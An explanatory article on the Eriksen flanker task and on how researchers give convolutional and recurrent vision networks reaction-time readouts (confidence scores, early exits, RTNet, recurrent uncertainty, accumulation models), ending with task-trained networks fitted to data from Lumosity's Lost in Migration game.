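# Do vision networks trained on a task reproduce human reaction times in the flanker task, and what can the comparison show?

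## What does the flanker task measure, and what pattern do people show?

The Eriksen flanker task is a laboratory test of selective attention. Participants see a short row of symbols on a screen and report the middle one (the target) as fast as possible while ignoring the ones beside it (the flankers). In the most common version, the symbols are arrows and participants answer by pressing a left or right key. People cannot ignore the flankers completely. They answer quickly and almost always correctly when all the arrows point the same way, but take tens of milliseconds longer and make more mistakes when the flankers point the opposite way from the target.

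Psychologists have studied this effect for half a century, and researchers have recently begun using it to test computer models of vision. A deep neural network can learn to report the direction of the middle arrow from the image alone. If such a network resembles human vision and decision-making, flankers that point the other way should affect it in much the same way as they affect people. That similarity needs to be specified in detail, because the human pattern includes much more than a difference between two averages.

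### From letters to arrows

Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced the flanker task in 1974, when researchers were focused on how people search a display. In a search task, participants have to find the target first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of searching from the effect of distraction. The Eriksens removed the need to search by always showing the target in the same place, either alone or with three letters on each side. Participants moved a lever one way for H or K and the other way for S or C.

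*The arrow of time* (Ridderinkhof, Wylie and colleagues, 2020) recounts the most important result, which came from comparing flankers that only looked different from the target with flankers that also called for a different response. People took about as long to respond to an H among Ks (KKKHKKK), which called for the same lever movement, as to an H among Hs. They took markedly longer and made more errors when the H was among Ss (SSSHSSS), which called for the opposite movement. The Eriksens concluded that people process the flankers far enough to activate the associated response, and then have to hold it back. They called this response competition.

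Later work mostly supports them, with a small amendment. Hübner and Töbel (2019), in *Conflict resolution in the Eriksen flanker task*, used a four-letter version of the task. In one condition, the flankers appeared 17 ms before the target, almost simultaneously with it. Mean reaction time (RT, the time from stimulus onset to response) was 494 ms when the flankers were the same letter as the target, 501 ms when they were a different letter with the same response, and 519 ms when they called for the opposite response. The difference in letters therefore added 7 ms, and the conflict between responses added another 18 ms.

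The competing response also shows up in the muscles. Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Distributional reaction time properties in the Eriksen task*, recorded the electrical activity of both thumbs while 16 people did a letter version of the task with two response buttons. Participants sometimes pressed the correct button after a small burst of activity in the wrong thumb, too weak to press the other button. When they were told to be accurate, this happened on about 11% of trials with matching flankers and 23% of trials with opposing ones.

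Arrows replaced letters in the late 1980s, in an experiment by Stoffels and van der Molen. An arrow already means left or right, so participants have no arbitrary rule to learn. The vocabulary carried over from the letter task:

- On a congruent trial the flankers call for the same response as the target (→→→→→).
- On an incongruent trial they call for a different one (←←→←←).
- On a neutral trial they call for none of the available responses. The experimenter may use dashes, arrows that point up or down, or no flankers at all.

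In the original arrow experiment, RTs with vertical flankers fell between the congruent and the incongruent ones.

Neutral trials let researchers separate the help from congruent flankers from the harm done by incongruent ones. Smith and Ulrich (2025), in *Decomposing delta plots*, did this with 25 people and a letter task. They found that harm made up most of the difference between congruent and incongruent trials, and that the help was small throughout. Many studies still leave out neutral trials, and most comparisons with networks use only congruent and incongruent ones.

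### The size of the effect

A recent data set gives a fair idea of ordinary performance. Williams, Bomyea and colleagues (2026), in *Repetitive negative thinking is associated with conflict-related neural activity*, tested 37 adults on 400 arrow trials each, half of them congruent, and showed the arrows for 200 ms. Mean RT was 396 ms on congruent trials and 442 ms on incongruent ones, and accuracy was 95% and 87%, respectively. The congruency effect, or how much incongruent flankers impair performance, was therefore 46 ms in RT and 8 percentage points in accuracy.

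The RT figure is fairly typical, but the accuracy figure is less so. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, gave a letter version of the task to 24 employees of an American research laboratory, who averaged 485 ms on congruent trials and 531 ms on incongruent trials. The effect was again 46 ms, although these participants were about 90 ms slower overall. But their accuracy dropped only from 98% to 96%.

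Part of the reason for such differences is that people can trade speed against accuracy. Burle and colleagues had the same participants do the task twice, once with the stress on accuracy and once with the stress on speed:

| Instruction | Congruent RT | Incongruent RT | Congruent errors | Incongruent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 441 ms | 474 ms | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Be fast | 358 ms | 382 ms | 5.7% | 14.2% |

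Under time pressure, the RT effect shrank from 33 to 24 ms while the error effect roughly tripled, from 2.7 to 8.5 points, so a model should be compared with people on both. A model that reproduces the human RT effect with far too few errors may have the wrong mechanism, or it may have the right one but favor accuracy over speed more than the people did.

The size of the effect also varies widely between people. In *Parallel activation of multiple languages in trilinguals*, a 2026 study that used the arrow task as a side measure, the average effect was 50.5 ms, but individual effects ranged from −7.7 ms (slightly faster on incongruent trials) to 133.4 ms. A model of the average person could be inaccurate for nearly every individual, which is one reason to fit a separate model to each person.

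### Looking past the average

A model that produces a congruency effect of 46 ms is a weak result, because almost any model with an adjustable setting for how much the flankers matter can match a single average. The same average can also come from different behaviour. Incongruent flankers might delay every response by the same amount, or they might barely affect fast responses and delay slow ones a lot. Psychologists therefore look at how the effect changes from fast responses to slow ones, using one standard graph for RT and another for accuracy.

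The graph for RT is the delta function. To construct it, one takes the correct responses only, sorts them from fastest to slowest separately for congruent and incongruent trials, and compares the two lists at matching percentiles. (The 20th percentile is the time that the fastest 20% of responses stay under.) Here is an invented example:

| Percentile | Congruent RT | Incongruent RT | Congruency effect | Midpoint of the two RTs |
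|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 420 ms | 450 ms | 30 ms | 435 ms |
| 50th | 500 ms | 550 ms | 50 ms | 525 ms |
| 80th | 620 ms | 700 ms | 80 ms | 660 ms |

The delta function plots the fourth column against the fifth. Here it rises, with about 22 ms more interference for each additional 100 ms of RT between the fast and slow ends. A model that adds 53 ms to every incongruent response would match the table's average over the three percentiles, to within rounding error, but its delta function would be flat. A model with effects of 80, 50 and 30 ms would also have that average, but its delta function would fall, so the average alone can't distinguish the three patterns.

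A delta function compares two distributions of reaction times, so it doesn't show interference building up during a single decision. The 450 ms and the 420 ms in the top row come from different trials. In the example, the gap between the 20th and the 80th percentile is 200 ms for congruent trials and 250 ms for incongruent ones. The rising line means that the slower condition is also more spread out.

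The conditional accuracy function shows how accuracy varies with RT, so it includes wrong responses as well as correct ones. One sorts all the responses in a condition by RT, divides them into equal groups, and calculates the percentage correct in each group. For example, a participant who completes 300 incongruent trials might get 75 of the fastest 100 responses right, 92 of the middle 100, and 97 of the slowest 100. Overall accuracy is 88%, and the function rises steeply before leveling off. If the same participant gets 97% right in all three groups of congruent trials, then most of the accuracy loss caused by the flankers is among fast responses. Overall accuracy again hides this pattern, since a model that gets 97% of its fast responses right, 92% of its middle ones, and 75% of its slow ones also scores 88%, even though most of its errors are slow.

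Because the delta function leaves out the errors, a model can match people on it and still make its mistakes at the wrong moments.

### The human benchmark

In a standard flanker task, people are slower and less accurate on incongruent trials. The difference in reaction time (RT) grows from fast responses to slow ones, and errors on incongruent trials cluster among the fast responses. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a review of one family of models, treat these as regularities that any general model of such tasks should reproduce. They also mention that in some experiments, changing the target's colour saturation shifts overall RT by roughly 50 ms but leaves the congruency effect about the same.

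The regularities also appear outside the laboratory. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2025), the most direct comparison of people with networks, used data from 75 people who played an online flanker game at home. The game has birds instead of arrows, four possible directions instead of two, and a display that can appear almost anywhere in the window. Every player had done at least 25,000 trials, yet their congruency effect still grew with RT, and on incongruent trials they still tended to be less accurate when they were fast.

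The rising delta function is less consistent than the slowing itself. In an experiment with 16 students, Hübner and Töbel measured effects of 29, 30, 31, 33 and 46 ms from the 10th to the 90th percentile of reaction time, so most of the growth came at the very slow end. Those figures pool three conditions in which the flankers preceded the target by 17, 100 or 400 ms, and taken separately, only the 17 ms condition had a slope reliably above zero. In their four-letter experiment, a lead of 400 ms made the slope negative. Ridderinkhof and colleagues describe a reversal of the effect among the slowest responses as a frequent finding in the arrow task, and attribute it to active suppression of the response the flankers prompt. Burle and colleagues found no such downturn in their data as a whole, but did find one under accuracy instructions when they looked only at trials with a false start in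 the wrong thumb. On balance, we should expect a rising line when target and flankers appear together, as they do in the game that Jaffe and colleagues used, but a slight bend at the slow end should not count against a model.

The related Simon task also shows that the delta function need not rise. Participants press a left or right key according to a feature such as the colour of a stimulus, which appears on the left or right of the screen. Its position is irrelevant, yet people are slower when it lies on the side opposite the correct key. With left and right positions, this effect usually shrinks as RT grows and may even reverse among the slowest responses. One exception is *No congruency sequence effect across Simon and Eriksen tasks*, a 2025 study in which the Simon delta function stayed level or rose. The average effects of the two tasks look alike, and researchers were persuaded largely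 by the delta functions that the tasks may involve different processes. Hübner and Töbel's negative slopes suggest that much of the difference comes from how far ahead of the relevant information the irrelevant information arrives.

The pattern of fast errors is better established, though researchers disagree about what changes within a trial to produce it. Hübner and Töbel describe it as ordinary for conflict tasks: accuracy on congruent trials is high at every speed, while accuracy on incongruent trials starts low and approaches the congruent level as responses get slower.

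### Two kinds of model

Reproducing all this starting from the image requires models of both vision and decision-making. Both kinds of model exist, and they come from different fields.

The usual model of vision is the convolutional network, a program that turns an image into a set of scores through a series of layers. The image enters as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Each layer consists of many units. A unit multiplies each number from a small patch of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, and typically passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, an operation called convolution, so weights that respond to a slanted edge, for example, respond to it anywhere. Units in deeper layers combine the results from earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more abstract features,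 such as an arrowhead or the direction of a whole arrow.

The last layer has one output for each possible response. The softmax formula turns these outputs into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, outputs of 2 for "left" and 0 for "right" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The weights start out as random numbers or as a copy of those in a network trained on another task. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. For each training image, the program computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the correct answer is "left" and 2.13 if it is "right". The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and changes the weight slightly in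 the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of steps, the network answers correctly on most images, including new ones. Jaffe and colleagues point out that these networks are attractive for psychology because they are image-computable, meaning that they accept any image as input without a hand-made description, and because their progression from small local features to abstract ones roughly parallels that of the visual areas in the primate brain.

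A standard network of this kind has no RTs. Easy and hard images pass through the same layers and need the same number of multiplications. The network produces all its scores at once, and running it again on the same image gives the same scores. It can make more errors on incongruent trials than on congruent ones, so it can have a congruency effect in accuracy. But it has no delta function or conditional accuracy function, because both sort responses by RT.

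Time is what the other kind of model is about. An evidence accumulation model treats a decision as the filling of a tally. Evidence for a response builds up until it reaches a threshold, and at that moment the model responds. The speed of the build-up is the drift rate. The threshold stands for caution: a high one makes responses slower and more accurate, a low one faster and more careless, which is the usual explanation for results like those in Burle and colleagues' two conditions. A fixed amount, or nearly fixed amount, of non-decision time covers everything else, chiefly the early processing of the stimulus and the movement of the finger. In the best-known version, the diffusion model, a single tally runs between an upper threshold for the correct response and a lower one for the error. Janczyk and colleagues write its state at time *t* as

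X(t) = μt + σB(t),

where μ is the drift rate, B(t) is a random walk that jostles the tally up and down, and σ sets the strength of the jostling. The randomness is why the same stimulus leads to a fast response on one trial, a slow one on the next, and now and then a wrong one.

For example, suppose such a model has no random noise within a trial, a threshold of 100 units and a non-decision time of 250 ms, but its drift rate varies from trial to trial. On congruent trials, the drift rate is 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4 units per millisecond on good, middling and poor trials respectively. Dividing the threshold by the drift rate and adding 250 gives RTs of 417, 450 and 500 ms. If incongruent flankers always reduce the drift rate by 0.1, the RTs become 450, 500 and 583 ms, so the congruency effects are 33, 50 and 83 ms.

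That is a rising delta function, even though interference doesn't grow during a trial in the example. The flankers subtract the same amount from every drift rate, and dividing by the drift rate turns that constant reduction into a larger delay on slower trials. Janczyk and colleagues likewise note that many RT models predict a rising delta function by default, so producing one is a fairly easy test for a model to pass. Fast errors are harder to produce, and the simplest accumulation models need an extra assumption to produce them.

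Williams and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to data from their 37 participants. As expected, the drift rate was clearly higher on congruent trials, and non-decision time was about 12 ms shorter. But the thresholds were also further apart on congruent trials, which the researchers had not expected. This is odd because participants could not know which kind of trial was coming, so they could hardly have adjusted their level of caution to suit it. The difference in thresholds quite possibly reflects some feature of the data, such as the fast errors, that a constant drift rate cannot account for.

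The deeper limitation is that the model does not take an image as input. The researcher labels certain trials as incongruent, then estimates their lower drift rate from the same RTs the model is supposed to explain. Nothing in the model connects that drift rate to the arrows on the screen, so if an experimenter moves the flankers further apart or shifts the whole row towards the edge of the display, the model has no drift rate for the new arrangement until someone collects more RTs and fits it again.

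## How can a vision network be given a reaction time?

A convolutional network has no reaction times (RTs) of its own, so researchers who want to compare it with people on speed have to add an RT readout, a rule that turns something the network computes into an RT or a substitute for one.

Some readouts produce milliseconds, because researchers have fitted a few constants to human RTs. Others produce a count of steps or a score without a unit. Any readout that ranks images can show that incongruent ones are slower, but the delta function also depends on how the size of that effect changes from fast to slow responses. Suppose a readout gives congruent images a score of 40 at the fast end and 60 at the slow end, and gives incongruent images 44 and 66. The congruency effect then grows from 4 to 6. Taking the logarithm of every score keeps the images in the same order but makes the effect equal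 at both ends, because 44 is 10% more than 40 and 66 is 10% more than 60. The slope of a network's delta function is therefore meaningful only if the scores increase linearly with time.

### Confidence in the answer

The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and treats a higher probability for its chosen answer as a faster response. It involves no fitting to human data and produces a ranking of images by predicted speed. The reasoning is that images for which a network gives two answers similar probabilities will often be hard for people too, and people take longer to respond to hard images.

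*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) gives this some support. People saw three images, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and had to find the odd one out. The researchers gave the same images to VGGT, a network trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of a scene, and derived its confidence from its estimates of how reliable its depth predictions were. This confidence correlated with human accuracy (r = 0.83 across 30 groups of trials) and was also related to human RT. But Bonnen and colleagues point out that accuracy and RT go together in people. A measure that predicts one will therefore usually predict the other, and the network's confidence may simply track how hard an image is.

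A researcher can get reaction times in milliseconds by passing the network's outputs to an evidence accumulation model. Holmes, Trueblood and their coworkers combined the two kinds of model to study decisions about naturalistic images, and Annis and coworkers have done similar work.

Suppose the target points left and the network's outputs are again 2 for "left" and 0 for "right", or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The image's plain confidence score is 0.88. Now suppose each response has its own tally, with a drift rate of 0.5 times its probability (in units per millisecond), a threshold of 100 units and a non-decision time of 250 ms. The "left" tally rises at 0.44 units per millisecond and reaches the threshold in 227 ms, before the "right" tally, which rises at 0.06 and would take about 1,700 ms. Adding the non-decision time gives a "left" response at 477 ms.

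A congruent image with outputs of 4 and 0 gives "left" a probability of 0.98 and an RT of 454 ms, which makes the congruency effect 23 ms. If the multiplier were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same network would have an effect of 47 ms. The multiplier, the threshold and the non-decision time all come from fitting human RTs, so the size of the effect in milliseconds depends heavily on the human data. The network determines the effect's direction and its approximate size relative to other RT differences between images.

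This version also gives the same response after the same delay every time it is shown a given image. To make RTs vary and produce occasional errors, the researcher has to add randomness to the tallies, for instance by drawing a new value for each drift rate on every trial. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, object that randomness added this late affects only the decision, whereas most of the variability in human responses probably arises earlier, when the stimulus is processed.

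Jaffe and colleagues learn the mapping through training. In their visual accumulator model (VAM), the network outputs the average drift rates directly, and the researchers fit the network and the accumulator together to one person's responses.

### How far the image has to travel

Other readouts measure how deep into the network an image has to go before an answer is available. In the best-known method, called early exits, the designer attaches a small classifier after each of several layers, and each classifier produces a probability for every possible answer. Processing stops at the first exit where the highest probability passes a chosen threshold. Easy images tend to exit earlier than hard ones. The RT is the number of the exit, or the amount of computation needed to reach it.

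Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, tried this with MSDNet, a network to which they gave seven exits. Five people sorted small, noisy photographs into ten categories and had to respond at a beep, which came between 200 and 1,000 ms after the image, depending on the block. The researchers then compared how accuracy grew with time in a person and with computation in the network. To put both on one axis they used

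F = (11/600)(T − 400),

where T is time in milliseconds and F is computation in millions of arithmetic operations. This allows 400 ms for everything outside the network, such as delays in the retina and the movement of the finger, and about 55 ms for each million operations. The first exit, at 3.56 million operations, then corresponds to 594 ms and the last, at 12.21 million, to 1,066 ms.

On this scale the human and network curves looked much alike, but two rising curves are not hard to line up when the constants and the image noise can be adjusted. Kumbhar and colleagues chose both constants by eye to match a single person, and they had to give the network far noisier images to bring its accuracy down to the human range.

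*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much larger comparison by several of the same researchers. In it, 148 people sorted photographs into 16 categories, responding at a beep that came at one of five delays from 500 to 1,500 ms. The researchers tested several networks that could each stop at five points, which they matched in order to the five delays. Two of the networks had early exits. A recurrent network, whose layers feed back into themselves, could run for more or fewer cycles. In a cascaded network, signals spread gradually from one block of layers to the next, so an early answer rests on partial results.

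The cascaded network came closest to the human curves, and the recurrent one was furthest from them. The cascade itself may not be the reason, though. Only the cascaded network's training explicitly encouraged accuracy to improve gradually from step to step, and a version with the same training but no cascade matched people about as well.

When people choose when to respond, they take longer on harder trials, which mixes the effect of time with the effect of difficulty. Making them respond at a beep avoids this problem. In the flanker task, however, researchers want to explain the extra time people take on harder trials. The benchmark measures a network's accuracy at a given stopping point, so it does not yield a reaction time for each image.

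Bonnen and colleagues measured processing depth in VGGT without adding exits. The main part of the network has 24 layers. At each layer, they compared the network's internal descriptions of the three images and took the image least like the other two as the odd one out. They then found the earliest layer at which this choice is correct and stays correct at every later layer, which they call the solution layer. Finding it requires no fitting to human data.

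When Bonnen and colleagues grouped the trials, human reaction time rose with the solution layer (r = 0.80), by about 31 ms per layer. The group averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between single trials, which makes a high correlation easier to get. With the network's confidence held constant, the correlation was small but reliably above zero (r = 0.16), apparently over single trials. The researchers warn that the relationship may show only that the same trials are hard for people and the network. People also move their eyes from image to image over three or four seconds, while the network makes a single pass.

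Another drawback of the solution layer for flanker studies is that it is defined only when the network's final answer is correct. Errors therefore have no RT, and a conditional accuracy function can't be computed without them.

### Adding up noisy passes

RTNet, the network that Rafiei and colleagues built, processes each image many times. An ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight. RTNet learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead, and draws a new set from those ranges on every pass, so the same image gives somewhat different outputs each time. The program adds up the outputs for each response until one total reaches a threshold. That response is the answer, and the number of passes is the RT. In symbols, if a(i,t) is the output for response i on pass t, the total after n passes is

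A(i,n) = a(i,1) + a(i,2) + … + a(i,n),

and the program stops at the first n for which the largest total is at least k, the threshold.

Take the incongruent image from before, which gave "left" a probability of 0.88, and suppose that this is now the average over passes. With a threshold of 3, one presentation might go like this:

| Pass | "Left" | "Right" | Total for "left" | Total for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
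| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.52 | 0.48 |

The reaction time is four passes. On another presentation, "left" might get 0.80, 0.45, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.85, and the response would take five passes. A run of passes that favoured "right" would produce an error.

The congruent image, at 0.98 per pass, would also usually take four passes, since three add up to only 2.94. So two images that differed by 23 ms under the drift-rate mapping can take the same number of passes on a typical trial here, and differ only in their averages over many trials. The count is especially coarse in two-choice tasks. The two probabilities add up to 1 on every pass, so with a threshold of 3 the response must come on pass 3, 4, 5 or 6. With left and right arrows, this readout would need a higher threshold to spread RTs over more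 values.

The published account leaves some doubt about what the program adds up. Rafiei and colleagues describe the outputs as probabilities, as in the example, so each pass could add at most 1 to a total. With their thresholds of 3 and 6, every RT would then be at least 3 passes, but they report RTs from 1 to 35 passes. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence accumulated in the same network as raw outputs, before softmax, which would explain the short RTs.

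To test RTNet, Rafiei and colleagues had 60 people identify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 under visual noise. Half the images had more noise than the rest, and the instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Everyone saw each of 480 images twice. The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet to recognise digits, each from a different random start. They then adjusted the image noise and the threshold until the network's accuracy was close to the human average. The resulting thresholds were 3 for the speed blocks and 6 for the accuracy blocks. They did not fit the network to human RTs, so its RTs are measured in passes and average 6.5.

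Like people, RTNet was slower and less accurate on noisier images, had a long tail of slow responses, and was slower on average when it made errors than when it was correct. It also predicted which images people would be slow on. The researchers estimated the highest correlation any model could reach with a person's RTs by correlating that person's RTs with the average of the other 59 people. RTNet's correlation was 80% of this ceiling for RT and 63% of the equivalent ceiling for accuracy. These figures pool all four conditions, and large differences between conditions raise a correlation, but RTNet also predicted RT better than three rival networks within each condition.

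RTNet's responses varied less than people's. When an image was repeated, people changed their answer for 36% of the images and RTNet for 20%, which Shekhar and colleagues list as a limitation of the model. Wider ranges for the weights would increase the variability, but Rafiei and colleagues chose not to tune it, partly because some human inconsistency comes from things the model leaves out, such as lapses of attention. Fitting RTNet to each person is harder because even a single trial takes so much computation, so Shekhar and colleagues used the same noise and threshold settings for everyone.

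### Networks that keep running

A recurrent network's activity keeps changing over a series of time steps after it receives an image. To give the network a reaction time, researchers have to turn that series into one number. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) measure how long the network remains uncertain.

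They train the network to produce an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Call this amount α, with a value of 1 when there is no evidence for the answer. If there are K answers, the uncertainty at time t is

ε(t) = K / S(t), where S(t) = α₁(t) + … + α_K(t).

The RT measure is the area under the uncertainty curve from the start to the last step, T:

ξ = ∫₀ᵀ ε(t) dt.

With two possible answers and no evidence, both amounts are 1, their sum S is 2 and the uncertainty is 1. If the amounts rise to 9 and 1, S is 10 and the uncertainty falls to 0.2. When the uncertainty falls later for an image, the area under its uncertainty curve is larger and the image counts as slower.

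The researchers trained a network for each of four tasks, using the correct answers and no human RTs:

- In a grouping task, the network judged whether two dots lay on the same object. It was right 98% of the time. The measure grew with the distance between the dots, and for images with both dots on one object it correlated with human RT at 0.31.
- In a task called Planko, it predicted which of two baskets a ball would land in after bouncing off a set of planks. It was right 84% of the time, and the correlation with human RT was again 0.31.
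- In mazes, it judged whether a path connected two points, with 99% accuracy. The measure rose with the length of the path (r = 0.84), as human RTs do in other maze studies, but the researchers had no human RTs for these mazes. They found no effect of the number of T-junctions, which is known to predict human RT.
- For photographs, it judged whether a scene was natural or man-made. On the images that people had seen it was right 73% of the time, and the correlation with human RT was 0.19.

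A correlation of 0.31 is respectable for a network trained without any human RTs, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in human RT between images.

The measure also summarizes a whole run, since the network always continues to the last step. A run with uncertainties of 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has a total of 2.3, and so does a run with 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the network stopped once its uncertainty fell below 0.25, the second run would end at the third step, while the first would not meet the criterion in its five steps.

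A more specific concern for flanker images is that the uncertainty depends only on the total evidence, not on how it is divided between the two responses. Amounts of 5 and 5 give the same uncertainty, 0.2, as amounts of 9 and 1, although 5 and 5 supports both responses equally. The uncertainty could therefore be low even when the target and flankers compete strongly. Training discourages evidence for wrong answers, which should make such cases less common, but an experimenter would need to check.

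A newer recurrent network learns how much time to use on each image. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained it on small photographs with a penalty for time as well as for errors. For each image, the network assigns weights to its five time steps and combines the answers from those steps according to the weights. The time used is the weighted average of the step numbers, so it has no unit. The network used more time when something covered part of the object. It used the least time on cars and the most on deer, as people did. Time per image also correlated with human RT when the researchers controlled for image difficulty, so it is less likely that the correlation arises only because the same images are hard for both.

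In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) train the number of steps directly against human RTs. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but the number of steps can change only by whole numbers, so they use an approximation that lets training adjust it. They also describe a version that learns the best balance between speed and accuracy without human data, and they report that it accounts well for human RTs. In a further version, a convolutional network supplies the input to the Wong–Wang model, an accumulation model in which groups of simulated neurons compete.

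Even a modest correlation with human RTs is informative if the network was trained without them. But if training pushed the network's step counts towards human RTs, a close match may show only that the training worked, and the useful tests are on patterns or images that the training left out.

### Spikes from a generative model

*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated nerve impulses, or spikes, as its source of randomness. Its model begins with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder is a generative model, meaning it learns to produce images and needs no labels. The code is a set of 128 firing rates, and training penalises both high rates and inaccurate reconstructions.

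On each simulated trial, the program generates random spikes at those rates, and a second network turns the spike counts so far into a probability for each answer. The trial ends when the entropy of the probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and is calculated as the sum of −p ln p over the answers. With two answers, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.37 when their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

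This stopping rule would handle conflict differently from RTNet's. RTNet stops as soon as one total reaches the threshold, even if another is nearly as high, and Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that such a response is practically a guess. Entropy stays high while two answers are nearly tied, so the model of Johnson and colleagues would keep collecting spikes.

Johnson and colleagues tested the model on handwritten digits. Its responses varied from trial to trial, its reaction time distributions had long tails of slow responses, and it became slower as the number of possible digits increased. A stricter threshold made it slower and more accurate. People show all of these patterns, but many accumulation models with no visual component can also produce the long tail and the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Johnson and colleagues did not fit the model to human data and have not yet compared the two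 quantitatively. The model's reaction times are in arbitrary units, and converting them to seconds would require a time constant estimated from human data.

They build on an earlier model by Christie and colleagues that accounts for interference in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. However, that model has a separate neuron for each stimulus and does not take images as input.

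### Different readouts, different answers

Two readouts can disagree about which of two images is faster, even in the same network. Suppose a network with four exits gives the correct answer these probabilities:

| Image | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Incongruent | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

With an early-exit threshold of 0.9, the network stops at exit 2 for the congruent image and at exit 4 for the incongruent one, which is a normal congruency effect. A measure like the solution layer shows no effect, because the correct answer leads from the first exit onwards for both images. Confidence in the final answer gives a reversed effect, because it is higher for the incongruent image. The measured RT therefore depends on both the network and the readout.

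Real networks show disagreements of this kind. Rafiei and colleagues built RTNet and an early-exit network on the same eight-layer design and tested both on the same digits. They trained the two separately, so the weights differed as well as the readouts. All 60 people were slower on the noisier images, as were 58 of the 60 copies of RTNet, but only 36 of the 60 copies of the early-exit network. The early-exit network also made its errors faster than its correct responses, because most of the errors came from the early layers. This counted against it because people's errors on the digits were slow, but it might count in its favour on incongruent flanker trials, where people's errors tend to be fast.

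The way people are timed can also change which network looks most human. The cascaded network did best in the benchmark of Subramanian and colleagues, where people answered at a beep. In the digit study, people answered when they were ready, and a cascaded network reached 20% of the ceiling for reaction time. The recurrent design that came last in the benchmark reached 64%, second only to RTNet. The benchmark used photographs rather than digits, so timing may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

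Shekhar and colleagues found something similar for confidence ratings. They kept RTNet fixed and compared seven formulas for turning its accumulated evidence into a rating. The formula that used the gap between the two highest totals fitted people's ratings best. Softmax, the standard choice for neural networks, came sixth. If they had tested only softmax, they would have concluded that RTNet was a much poorer model of human confidence.

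Most work on readouts has used digits, photographs, mazes and three-dimensional shapes. For flanker images, researchers have used confidence in the final answer for networks trained only on the task, and drift rates fitted to human data in the VAM. Confidence alone can only rank the images, so of the two approaches, only the VAM can be tested on the shape of the RT distributions.

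## Do networks trained only on the task show flanker interference?

In the most direct test so far, incongruent flankers made task-optimized networks less confident but not less accurate. Such networks learn only from the correct answers, without any human data. Jaffe and colleagues trained 75 of them on images from the online flanker game. The networks produced no RTs, so it is disputed whether their lower confidence amounts to the slowing seen in humans.

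### The game and its players

The game, Lost in Migration, is part of Lumosity, a commercial brain-training programme. The player presses the arrow key that matches the direction of the central bird, the target, in a small flock. The target and the other birds, the flankers, can each point left, right, up or down. The flock has seven possible layouts: a horizontal line, a vertical line, a cross, or a V turned one of four ways. Its centre can be almost anywhere in a window of 640 by 480 pixels. About half the trials are congruent, and the score rewards speed and accuracy.

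Lost in Migration is harder for a network than a standard row of arrows because the position and layout of the birds change. With a fixed row, a network could learn to use only one patch of the image, but in the game it must also locate the middle bird.

The players were Lumosity users who had signed up between mid-2015 and mid-2020. They lived in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United States, were between 18 and 89 years old, and had played the game only in a web browser. Each had completed at least 200 games, with at least 25,000 usable trials from the 50th game onwards. Jaffe and colleagues excluded one person who was right only 33% of the time, then took all 19 eligible people under 40 and drew the rest at random. The average age was 56.

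For each player, they discarded the first 49 games to reduce the effects of learning, removed responses of 250 ms or less and extreme outliers, and then kept the next 25,000 trials. The players are older and far more practised than the students in most flanker experiments. Their practice makes the comparison with networks fairer in one respect, since networks are also trained on thousands of images from the game before testing.

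### How the networks learned the game

Jaffe and colleagues trained one network for each player, on images from that player's trials. They rebuilt the images from the game records, left out the score and the clock, used the same blue background throughout, and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. Each network had 16,250 images for training, 3,750 for monitoring progress, and 5,000 for the final test.

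The networks have six convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Four outputs follow, one for each direction, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The first two layers started with weights copied from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the others started with random weights. Training then adjusted all the weights to reduce cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability.

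The correct answer in training was always the true direction of the central bird, and the players' key presses and RTs were not used. Jaffe and colleagues clarified this for a reviewer, who saw that there was one network per player and suspected that each had learned to predict that player's responses. Each task-optimized network was paired with a player only so that it saw the same images as that player's VAM.

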